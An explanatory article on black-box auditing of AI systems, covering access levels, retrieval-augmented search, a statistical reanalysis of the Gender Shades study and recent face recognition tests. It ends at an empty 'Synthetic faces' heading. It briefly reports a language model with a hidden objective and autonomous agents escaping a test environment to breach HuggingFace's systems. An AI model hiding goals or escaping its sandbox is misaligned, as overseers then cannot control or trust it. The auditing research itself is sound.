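# Black-box auditing of AI systems since Gender Shades, and why it rarely locates the cause of a failure

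## What a black-box audit is and what it can observe

A black-box audit is an evaluation of an AI system by people who can only choose its inputs and see its outputs. Journalists, academics and campaign groups rely on this method because the company that runs the system usually keeps the code, the model and the logs private. The best-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through commercial products that classify a person's gender and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Researchers have since audited many other systems this way, recently including AI search tools that look up documents and write an answer from them.

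The word "audit" is used loosely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines it as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against predetermined criteria, which would cover a check of a company's accounts as well as a test of a chatbot. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) uses a narrower definition to decide which papers to count, including only empirical studies "investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". Of the 62 studies that met this definition, 25 examined search algorithms, the most common target, so auditors had plenty of experience with search engines before those engines began generating text.

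### Levels of access

Auditors differ in how much of a system they can access, and most of the literature classifies them by that access, using terms from software testing. Later writers tend to start from the classification in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Anyone with a ChatGPT account has black-box access to the model, meaning they can type a prompt and read the reply. Cen and Alur compare auditing with this access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also had the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, could take the car apart and inspect every component.

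White-box access lets an auditor inspect the full system, including its weights and activations (the intermediate values a neural network computes on the way to an output), and train the model further. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams of auditors examined a language model with a hidden objective. A team that had the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not.

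Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but its definition varies. The standard example in Casper and colleagues is seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also includes the ability to train the model further on one's own data, which Casper and colleagues classify as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the term to what a business holds when it builds a product on another company's model: logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's weights.

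For AI search, access to logs probably matters most. An auditor could look up in the logs which documents the model received when it answered a particular question, but could not work this out from a complete copy of the weights alone.

Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The change amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Users had seen the effects for years, but the public learned of the weighting and the findings in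 2021, from documents a whistleblower disclosed.

Internal access here means being able to see what passes between a system's stages, or its code, weights or activations. Few outsiders have it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. Trusted third parties may have less access than this suggests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access to the most advanced systems is often limited to an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, and depends on the developer's discretion.

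Higher levels of access do not always include the lower ones. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The researchers also could not query the main model involved, although every black-box auditor can query the model being audited.

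### From paired testers to sock puppets

The method predates the AI systems it is now used to test. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination, when no statute forbade it and persuasion was the only remedy. From the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funded such work nationally. In *Paired Testing Methodology*, the economist Stephen Ross describes how researchers match two testers, one white and one from a minority, on every characteristic relevant to the transaction, then send both to make the same inquiry under closely similar conditions. HUD released national studies of this kind in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The last comprised 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents and landlords in that study still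 recommended and showed fewer homes to minority testers, according to PRRAC's *New Report Demonstrates Persistence of Housing Discrimination*.

Two human testers always differ in more than race, however well the researcher matches them. Studies of hiring avoided this problem by sending résumés instead of people. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the applicant's name to signal race. The résumés with Black-sounding names drew markedly fewer callbacks.

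This design isolates a cause in one sense. If names are assigned to résumés at random, a consistent gap in callbacks comes from the name. But the audit doesn't show what happened inside the firm. A clerk or a manager may have rejected the application, or both may have followed a policy. Vecchione and colleagues similarly complain that audit studies give only a "thin slice" of a process. They cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, of which just 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

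*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the audit study to internet platforms. It opens with SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

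Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs, the first of which is a code audit, or reading the disclosed algorithm. They expected little from it, because discrimination is not spelled out in a line of code and expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what Reddit's published ranking code did. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people about their ordinary searches and results, or collect these with their consent. In a scraping audit, researchers send a platform repeated queries and record what comes back, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* did to establish that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 micro-genres. A sock puppet audit is the classic paired test with computer programs posing as the testers. A crowdsourced audit uses human testers again, recruited online in large numbers. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, in good part because American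 computer-misuse law made the automated designs legally risky.

Of these, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing fit the definition of a black-box audit. A code audit requires more access, and a user survey provides less because the researchers do not choose the inputs. Sandvig and colleagues also warn that surveys and scraping give weak evidence about cause, because the researcher does not manipulate anything or assign it at random. Gender Shades most resembles scraping. Buolamwini and Gebru sent images to companies' interfaces and compared error rates between groups. Unlike two copies of a résumé, photographs of different people differ in many ways.

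The target of audits also changed when they moved to platforms. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually examines one system with one owner, who could in principle find and repair the faulty part.

### How an AI search system produces an answer

In an AI search system there are at least two parts to choose from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One component, the retriever, converted the question into a list of numbers, compared it with a similar list for every passage, and picked the five or ten (in some settings more) that matched best. The other, the generator, was a language model that took the question together with a retrieved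 passage and produced the answer. For a question $x$, a passage $z$ and an answer $y$, the simpler of their two versions gives

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $\eta$ stands for the retriever's parameters and $\theta$ for the generator's. The first factor is retrieval: how strongly the system favours passage $z$ for this question. The second is generation: how likely the model is to write $y$ given that passage. The sum runs over the $k$ best passages, so $z$ drops out of the left-hand side. A user who receives $y$ has no direct sight of it.

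The generator can also draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its training without any retrieved passage. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

Current products search the live web and let the language model run the search, but the order of events is much the same:

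1. The user asks a question.
2. The model either answers from parametric knowledge or writes one or more search queries.
3. A search engine returns results, and the system selects text from them to put in front of the model.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the selected passages.
5. The system attaches citations that link parts of the answer to web pages.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times before any answer appears. A person using a search app reliably sees the question, the answer and the links. Developers who connect to the same companies' models through an API get more. The documentation that Google and OpenAI publish for them, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, describe what comes back:

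| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Pages found | Only those cited | Full list of addresses, on request | Addresses and titles |
| Text given to the model | No | Addresses only | Encrypted, except up to 150 characters per citation |
| Answer and citations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer who can see the queries technically already has a little internal access. A trace is a full record of one run, with the queries, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the answer. These interfaces show parts of the trace, but not the text that the model worked from.

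A page's address does not show how much of its text reached the model. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search text, without promising an exact quantity, so the same page can contribute more or less text. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model by default writes and runs code that filters the results before they reach it. A sample answer in Anthropic's documentation states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The visible snippet of cited text includes the date but breaks off before any mention of a birthplace. An outsider can check the town in the Wikipedia article, but cannot tell from the response whether the model took "Petoskey" from the retrieved text or from its training.

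### Detecting, measuring and locating a failure

Detecting a failure means establishing that a system goes wrong at all, and a single bad output can be enough. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Twitter user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague and noticed that the site's automatic preview had cropped the colleague out. Other users then posted their own test images. Twitter said it had tested the service for bias before using it.

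Measuring a failure means finding out how often it happens and to whom. Auditors usually measure a subgroup error rate, the share of one group's cases that the system gets wrong, which requires a planned sample. Black-box auditors are well placed to do this. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained simulated auditors to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Additional queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's inner layers did. The classifiers, with five input features each, were far simpler than a commercial product, but more queries should help there too, because a rate is a property of the outputs and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. The simulated auditors did need the inner layers for another task, catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as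 the response to another.

Locating a failure means identifying the part of the system that produced it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the fault may lie in data collection or the connections between subsystems rather than in the model. Casper and colleagues observe that a black-box auditor cannot study these parts separately or even tell which parts exist; the auditor cannot distinguish a filter on the inputs or outputs from the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an attacker's instruction in a prompt, a model update, or weak checks on the tool that executes transactions. The firm can search its logs and replay the components it controls, and the model's provider can examine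 the training data. A regulator with only the outputs has to build a substitute model and reason from its behavior, and reaches a conclusion with much less confidence than the firm or the provider.

Locating a failure in AI search starts with working out whether it occurred in retrieval or generation. Suppose the answer about Shannon had named the wrong town, an error that would look the same to the user whichever stage caused it. If the passages given to the model lacked his birthplace, retrieval failed, and the repair lies in the search queries, the index or the selection of text. If the passages contained his birthplace and the model wrote something else, generation failed, and a better search engine would not help.

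## Building a test set and comparing groups: the Gender Shades audit of 2018

To measure error rates for subgroups, an auditor needs enough cases from each group and a correct answer for every case. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) wanted to measure how often commercial software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women, but the standard collections of face photographs contained too few of them to do so.

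Gender Shades examined two existing collections of face photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first, IJB-A, in 2015. It covered 500 public figures, and its makers aimed for geographic diversity. They also avoided using face-detection software to pick the images, because any faces the software missed would be left out of the test too. The second, Adience, dates from 2014 and was used to test software that estimates gender and age. One of its two authors assigned a skin type to one photograph of each person in the two collections. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose photographs were clear enough to label.

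IJB-A included 22 darker-skinned women, 4.4% of its subjects. If a classifier got five of them wrong, its true error rate for such women could plausibly be between 10% and 43%. A 2015 NIST report on gender classifiers had a similar gap in coverage. It found nine algorithms less accurate on women than on men, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

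### Choosing and labelling the faces

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures with known identities, and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences. They needed similar numbers of women and men, so they picked countries from a ranking of parliaments by share of women. Rwanda ranked first, and several Nordic countries were in the top ten. Most of the lighter-skinned faces came from Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and the darker-skinned ones came from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, the three highest-ranked African countries.

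Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. Skin type also affects the photograph, since default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. The paper used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, I to VI, and which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators labelled gender based on the person's name, title and appearance.

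A skin type read from a photograph can easily be off by one, so Gender Shades merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". It then split each category by gender, making four groups. The published percentages correspond to about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

### Querying three products

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold through their APIs. It included Microsoft and IBM because they had large market shares and public demonstrations. Google offered no gender classifier to the public at the time. Face++ was included to test a suggestion from earlier research that face recognition systems work better on people from the region where they were developed. The test set included no Asian parliament, so it was poorly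 suited to testing this.

None of the three companies reported in its documentation how well its classifier performed on existing gender benchmarks, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Each product returned "female" or "male" for a face. IBM's also returned a confidence score, which tended to be lower for darker-skinned women than for anyone else.

These are the shares of each group that the products got wrong, as Buolamwini and Gebru published them:

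| Group (approximate size) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (271) | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men (318) | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women (296) | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men (385) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone (1,270) | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company could have advertised the bottom row as an accuracy of 93.7%, 90.0% or 87.9%. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people but almost none of the darker-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to roughly 72% of each product's errors.

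The overall figure also depends on who is in the test set. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the people and the product gets a share $e_g$ of that group wrong, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

Weighting Microsoft's four group error rates by each group's share of the Gender Shades test set gives the published overall error rate of 6.3%. With Adience's mix of people, the same group rates would give an overall error rate of 2.7%, and with IJB-A's mix, 2.2%. A buyer comparing those scores would see a product that was right about 97% or 98% of the time, even though it would still be wrong for about one in five darker-skinned women.

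### How much of this could be chance

The published table has no margins of error, but they are easy to work out from the group sizes. For an observed error rate $\hat p$ among $n$ people, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.208$ and $n = 271$, the margin is just under 5 percentage points, so Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was probably between 16% and 26%. IBM's was probably between about 29% and 40%, and the interval for Face++ is almost the same. Microsoft's product was therefore better than the other two on this group by more than chance would explain, but the difference between IBM and Face++ is too small to rank them.

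The formula breaks down when a product makes no errors, as Microsoft's did on lighter-skinned men, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in 385 independent cases is $(1-p)^{385}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.8%. A perfect score on 385 people is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%, the rate measured for Face++ on the same group. The three products' results for lighter-skinned men differ by three people at most. Similarly, the paper's finding that Face++ classified darker-skinned men best rests on about two errors among them, against three among lighter-skinned men.

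None of this changes the main finding. Microsoft's error rate is 16% at the low end for darker-skinned women and 0.8% at the high end for lighter-skinned men, which still leaves a gap of 15 percentage points.

Ratios of error rates are much less stable than differences in percentage points. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the study, Buolamwini (2017) reported that the best classifier was 32 times as likely to be wrong about a darker-skinned woman as about a lighter-skinned man. Such a ratio cannot be calculated for Microsoft from the 2018 table, because its error rate for lighter-skinned men was zero. IBM's ratio is over 100, but it rests on a single misclassified man. A second would have halved the ratio and barely changed the difference in percentage points.

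These margins cover only sampling error, and they treat the portraits as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. The portraits came from six parliaments, and skin type was closely tied to country. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in the three African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Comparing results by skin type therefore partly meant comparing the work of different photographers, so Gender Shades repeated the analysis on South Africa's members alone.

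### Two rows with the wrong names

The paper's full table has more rows than the one above, and two of them appear to have their labels swapped. One is labelled "positive predictive value" (PPV), or precision, which for the answer "female" is the share of faces labelled female that are women's. The other is labelled "true positive rate" (TPR), which is the share of women whom the product labels female. The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus PPV. By that definition, IBM's 34.7% would mean that about a third of the darker-skinned faces its product labelled female belonged to men. Readers have generally understood it to mean that the product misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

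Arithmetic can settle which is right. For IBM, the PPV row gives 65.3% for darker-skinned women and 88.0% for darker-skinned men. Suppose these are really the shares of each group that IBM classified correctly:

1. Of 271 women, IBM labelled 177 female and 94 male.
2. Of 318 men, it labelled 280 male and 38 female.
3. It therefore labelled 215 faces female, of which 177, or 82.3%, were women.

The row labelled TPR gives exactly 82.3% for darker-skinned women. If the printed labels were correct, IBM would have recognised 82.3% of darker-skinned women and 74.8% of darker-skinned men, giving a precision of about 74% for "female". The table gives 65.3%, so the numbers fit only if the TPR and precision labels are swapped. The text also suggests a swap, because Buolamwini and Gebru explain women's high "true positive rates" by noting that a prediction of "female" is more likely to be correct than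 one of "male", which describes precision.

The usual reading of the headline figures is correct, and IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The paper's remarks about false positives need correcting. Gender Shades reports that Face++'s false positive rate for women was more than 13 times its rate for men. A false positive for "female" ordinarily means a man labelled female, but Face++ labelled only 0.7% of men female, while it labelled 21.3% of women male. The table's "false positive" figure for women, 14.9%, is the share of faces labelled male that were women.

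The table's 6.0% error rate for lighter-skinned women at Face++ also looks wrong. Face++ misclassified 4.7% of the 681 lighter-skinned people, or 32. About three of these were men, which leaves 29 errors among the 296 women, a rate of nearly 10%. The totals for all women and for the whole test set imply a similar rate, between 9% and 10%. Darker-skinned women still had by far the highest error rate, but the gap between them and lighter-skinned women at Face++ was probably about 25 points instead of 28.5.

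### Choices open to criticism

The audit used two gender labels because the products did. Buolamwini and Gebru call this view of gender reductionist and note that it does not address transgender identities. The companies did not explain whether their software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. In the study, an error is a disagreement between the software and the annotators, who relied on names, titles and appearance. That standard is reasonable for members of parliament with public biographies. However, the audit did not measure how the products treated people who fit neither label, or whose appearance might lead annotators and software to the same mistake.

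The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse at the darker end. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others perceive as White, and the other three must cover most of the world. Merging the six into two loses more detail, although a supplement to the paper breaks the results down by type. Gender Shades deliberately chose countries at opposite ends of the scale to make the contrast clear, so its results are less informative about people in the middle. The four groups also ignore age, and parliaments contain no children and few very young adults.

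Official portraits are easy to classify because they have steady lighting, a fixed pose, and a neutral or smiling face. Gender Shades deliberately used them as an "optimistic sample" and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. That is plausible, but the paper did not test it, and its data don't show whether the gap between groups would widen or narrow. Poor lighting could also raise the error rate for lighter-skinned men.

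The results also describe three products as they were in the spring of 2017. A company can replace the model behind an API at any time, and customers may see no change in the interface. The error rates are therefore historical and can't be assumed to describe what these companies, or any others, sell today.

### Tests of face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Government laboratories now publish test results by demographic group, but mostly for face recognition, which is a different task from gender classification. A gender classifier puts one face into a category, while a recognition system compares faces, either to check whether two photographs show the same person or to search a database for someone. A recognition system can match two different people (a false positive) or miss a match that exists (a false negative). Neither error rate can be inferred from how accurately a product classifies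 gender.

The system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Buolamwini and Gebru had complained that customers could not see the thresholds in the products of 2017, and so could not choose their own balance between the two kinds of error.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers algorithms that developers submit to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. For false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a match. It then measures the false positive rate separately across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, using good frontal portraits. False negatives depend heavily on photo quality, so NIST measures them on airport immigration photos instead.

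In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Some algorithms have improved a good deal since. The vendor Cognitec cut the false match rate for the group its software did worst on, West African women aged 65 and over, from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The newer rate is still more than 100 times the overall rate of 0.003% that NIST sets. In September 2026, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported that the differences between groups persisted in the latest results.

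The most detailed recent figures come from Britain, where police use an older Cognitec product to look for suspects among custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month in a database of some 19 million images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes testing the product on 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The testers searched for the volunteers' photographs in a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by ethnicity and gender. The database also held a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore a false positive.

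Because the testers had the similarity scores, they could apply any threshold to the same searches:

| Group | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Correct match found, threshold 0.8 | Correct match found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
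| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the product found nearly every correct match for every group, but about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database incorrectly returned a match. As with Face++ in 2017, splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have hidden this, because the false-positive rate for Black people overall was 5.5% and almost all of the false positives came from searches for women. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the disparity shifted to missed matches, with the product missing 17% of the correct matches for Black men and 1% of those for Asian men.

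Which error matters more depends on how the result is used. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person from the database on a list of possible suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, that involved a mistaken match in the United States by March 2026. It adds that the way officers use the results is a large part of the problem. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

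The British test also shows why an auditor should count people as well as photographs. Its 60 Black women probably accounted for nearly 600 of the searches for which the database held no correct match. If each search were independent, the standard error on their 9.9% false match rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory gives 2.6, which puts the rate between about 5% and 15%. The error is probably larger because a woman who resembles someone in the database is likely to trigger false matches with several of her photographs. Gender Shades avoided this problem by using one portrait per person.

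The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the new algorithm found every correct match and returned no false positives for any group. That is a great improvement over the old algorithm, which was tested on the same volunteers. But as with Microsoft's perfect score, the true error rate could be above zero. If none of 60 Black women triggers a false positive, up to 5% of Black women could still do so. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test one, which creates more chances of a false match.

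A test can also find no significant difference between groups because it contains too few errors, so a system judged by statistical significance would pass a smaller test more easily. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) covered a system that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which police have used, the system produced seven false alerts, all from three volunteers, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory judged the differences between groups not statistically significant and, under its criteria, considered the system equitable at that setting. It also acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference.

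At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups became significant. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. For a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory estimated the rate for Black women at about 1 in 375, well above the maximum of 1 in 1,000 suggested in police guidance, and considered the system not equitable. The public summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds considered but gives the findings on group differences only for 55 and 63.

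## Changing the inputs to look for a cause: what explained the Gender Shades errors

A table of error rates shows whose faces a product gets wrong, but not what causes the errors. The darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades test set may also have differed from the lighter-skinned women in hairstyle, facial structure and make-up, and most of them had different photographers. To separate these explanations, an auditor has to change one feature while holding others constant, either by choosing photographs carefully or by editing them.

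### The South African portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru repeated their analysis on members of South Africa's parliament alone, to check whether the lower resolution and more varied poses of the African portraits explained the gap in error rates. The South African portraits had about the same resolution as the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of the six countries. They showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members. Microsoft's product misclassified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, IBM's 33.1% and Face++'s 36.0%. No product misclassified more than 5.7% of any other group.

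Only about 27 of the lighter-skinned members were women. Every product classified all of them correctly, but with so few people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. For darker-skinned women, even Microsoft's error rate was probably at least 17%. Some gap therefore remains, and image quality can't explain all of it.

Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether skin colour itself caused the errors. They warned that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or "gender display norms" that were rare in the companies' training data. For example, a product might misclassify a darker-skinned woman because her hair is cropped short. They couldn't separate these explanations with their test set, because each person appeared in it once, with one skin tone and one hairstyle.

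### Lightening and darkening the faces

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tried editing the photographs. All ten authors worked at IBM Research and were investigating their employer's product, which had the highest overall error rate in Gender Shades.

They did not use the original test set because of its terms of use, so they collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and did their own labelling of each person as light-skinned or dark-skinned. IBM's Watson classifier had also changed. The version they tested in August 2018 misclassified 17.5% of darker-skinned women, about half the 2017 figure, and 1.5% of lighter-skinned women. Their experiments therefore examine a similar gap in a later product, and relate only indirectly to the errors that Gender Shades counted.

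Watson suited the experiment because it gave a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a face was to be male. That score could show a small change even when the label stayed the same.

To change only skin tone, the researchers described each pixel by its brightness and two colour values. Across the portraits, the colour values of skin were nearly the same for light-skinned and dark-skinned people, and almost all the variation was in brightness, so they adjusted brightness, using two methods. The simpler one added or subtracted a constant so that the most common brightness of the skin reached a new level. The other, optimal transport, gave the skin the whole range of brightness values found in another person's face while altering the picture as little as possible. It produced more realistic faces but took up to a minute per image, so the researchers used only ten target faces.

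| | Simple shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less when lightened | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darker-skinned women classified correctly only when lightened (of 212) | 5 | 9 |
| Lighter-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less when darkened | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Lighter-skinned women misclassified only when darkened (of 296) | 0 | 2 |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is slightly too strong. Most of the 212 women were already classified correctly, so lightening their skin could only correct the 37 or so errors. It corrected five to nine of them, or 14% to 24%. Skin tone seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

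In *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar tested the same edits on DEX, an open-source classifier from ETH Zurich, and got a similar result. Depending on the method, lightening corrected the classification of 8 or 10 of 177 darker-skinned women, between a fifth and a quarter of those DEX had misclassified.

Muthukumar acknowledges that the edited faces do not always look real and that neither method separates skin tone from lighting. An unrealistic edit could hide a real effect of skin tone or create a false one. The ideal experiment would vary the same person's skin tone by tanning, but that would have its own problems.

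### Hair length and cropped faces

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson misclassified had short hair, so they sorted all the women by hair length. Watson correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%).

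These numbers give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from hair length. The first sum below is the error rate for darker-skinned women with their actual mix of hair lengths. The second is what it would be if short hair were only as common among them as among lighter-skinned women:

$$0.72 \times 25\% + 0.28 \times 8\% \approx 20\%$$

$$0.46 \times 25\% + 0.54 \times 8\% \approx 16\%$$

The same calculation gives an error rate of about 5% for lighter-skinned women. The difference in hair length would then account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points between the two groups. This estimate is approximate because the paper's figures are not quite consistent. Its overall error rates are 17.5% and 1.5%, rather than the 20% and 5% calculated here.

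Editing only a person's hairstyle was too difficult in 2018, so the researchers removed the hair by cropping the pictures to the face. They could not restrict Watson's gender service to the cropped area, so they trained new classifiers on cropped faces, using numerical descriptions of each face from either another Watson service or a publicly available network. With Watson's descriptions, the new classifier correctly classified 80.6% of lighter-skinned women and 66.3% of darker-skinned women. With the public network's descriptions, the gap between the two groups was 15 to 20 percentage points, depending on the settings.

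They took this as evidence that hair wasn't the cause either. But the test shows only that a gap can arise when a classifier is given images without hair. Watson's gender service was given images with hair, and its results for short-haired and long-haired women suggest that it may have relied on hair. Its gap could therefore have a different cause, even if it was similar to the gap in the test.

### A substitute for the closed model

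Muthukumar and colleagues wanted to look inside the network to find out which facial features mattered. Although they worked for IBM, they had only black-box access to Watson for this study and could not see its architecture or intermediate layers. They instead trained a small neural network on 162,768 photographs of celebrities and examined that.

Their method looks for the smallest part of a picture that is enough, by itself, for the network to give the same label. For a picture $X$, it searches for a reduced picture $\Delta$ that minimises

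$$c\, f_\kappa(X, \Delta) + \beta \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is large if the network no longer gives $\Delta$ the label it gave $X$. The other two grow with the amount of the picture that remains, and the constants $c$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms. The parts that remained were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. The researchers suggested that the network had learned to recognise women by the make-up that celebrities wear in photographs, and that differences between ethnic groups in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks lead to the unequal error rates.

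That is a reasonable hypothesis about Watson, but the evidence for it comes from the substitute. The substitute misclassified 13.2% of lighter-skinned women, nearly nine times Watson's rate, and the paper does not report whether the two failed on the same faces. The paper's sample pictures also come from people whom the substitute classified correctly, so they show what was enough for a correct answer but don't directly explain the errors. Black-box access would have allowed a more direct test, such as adding lipstick to the portraits or removing it and sending the edited images to Watson, but the paper reports no such test.

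### Synthetic faces

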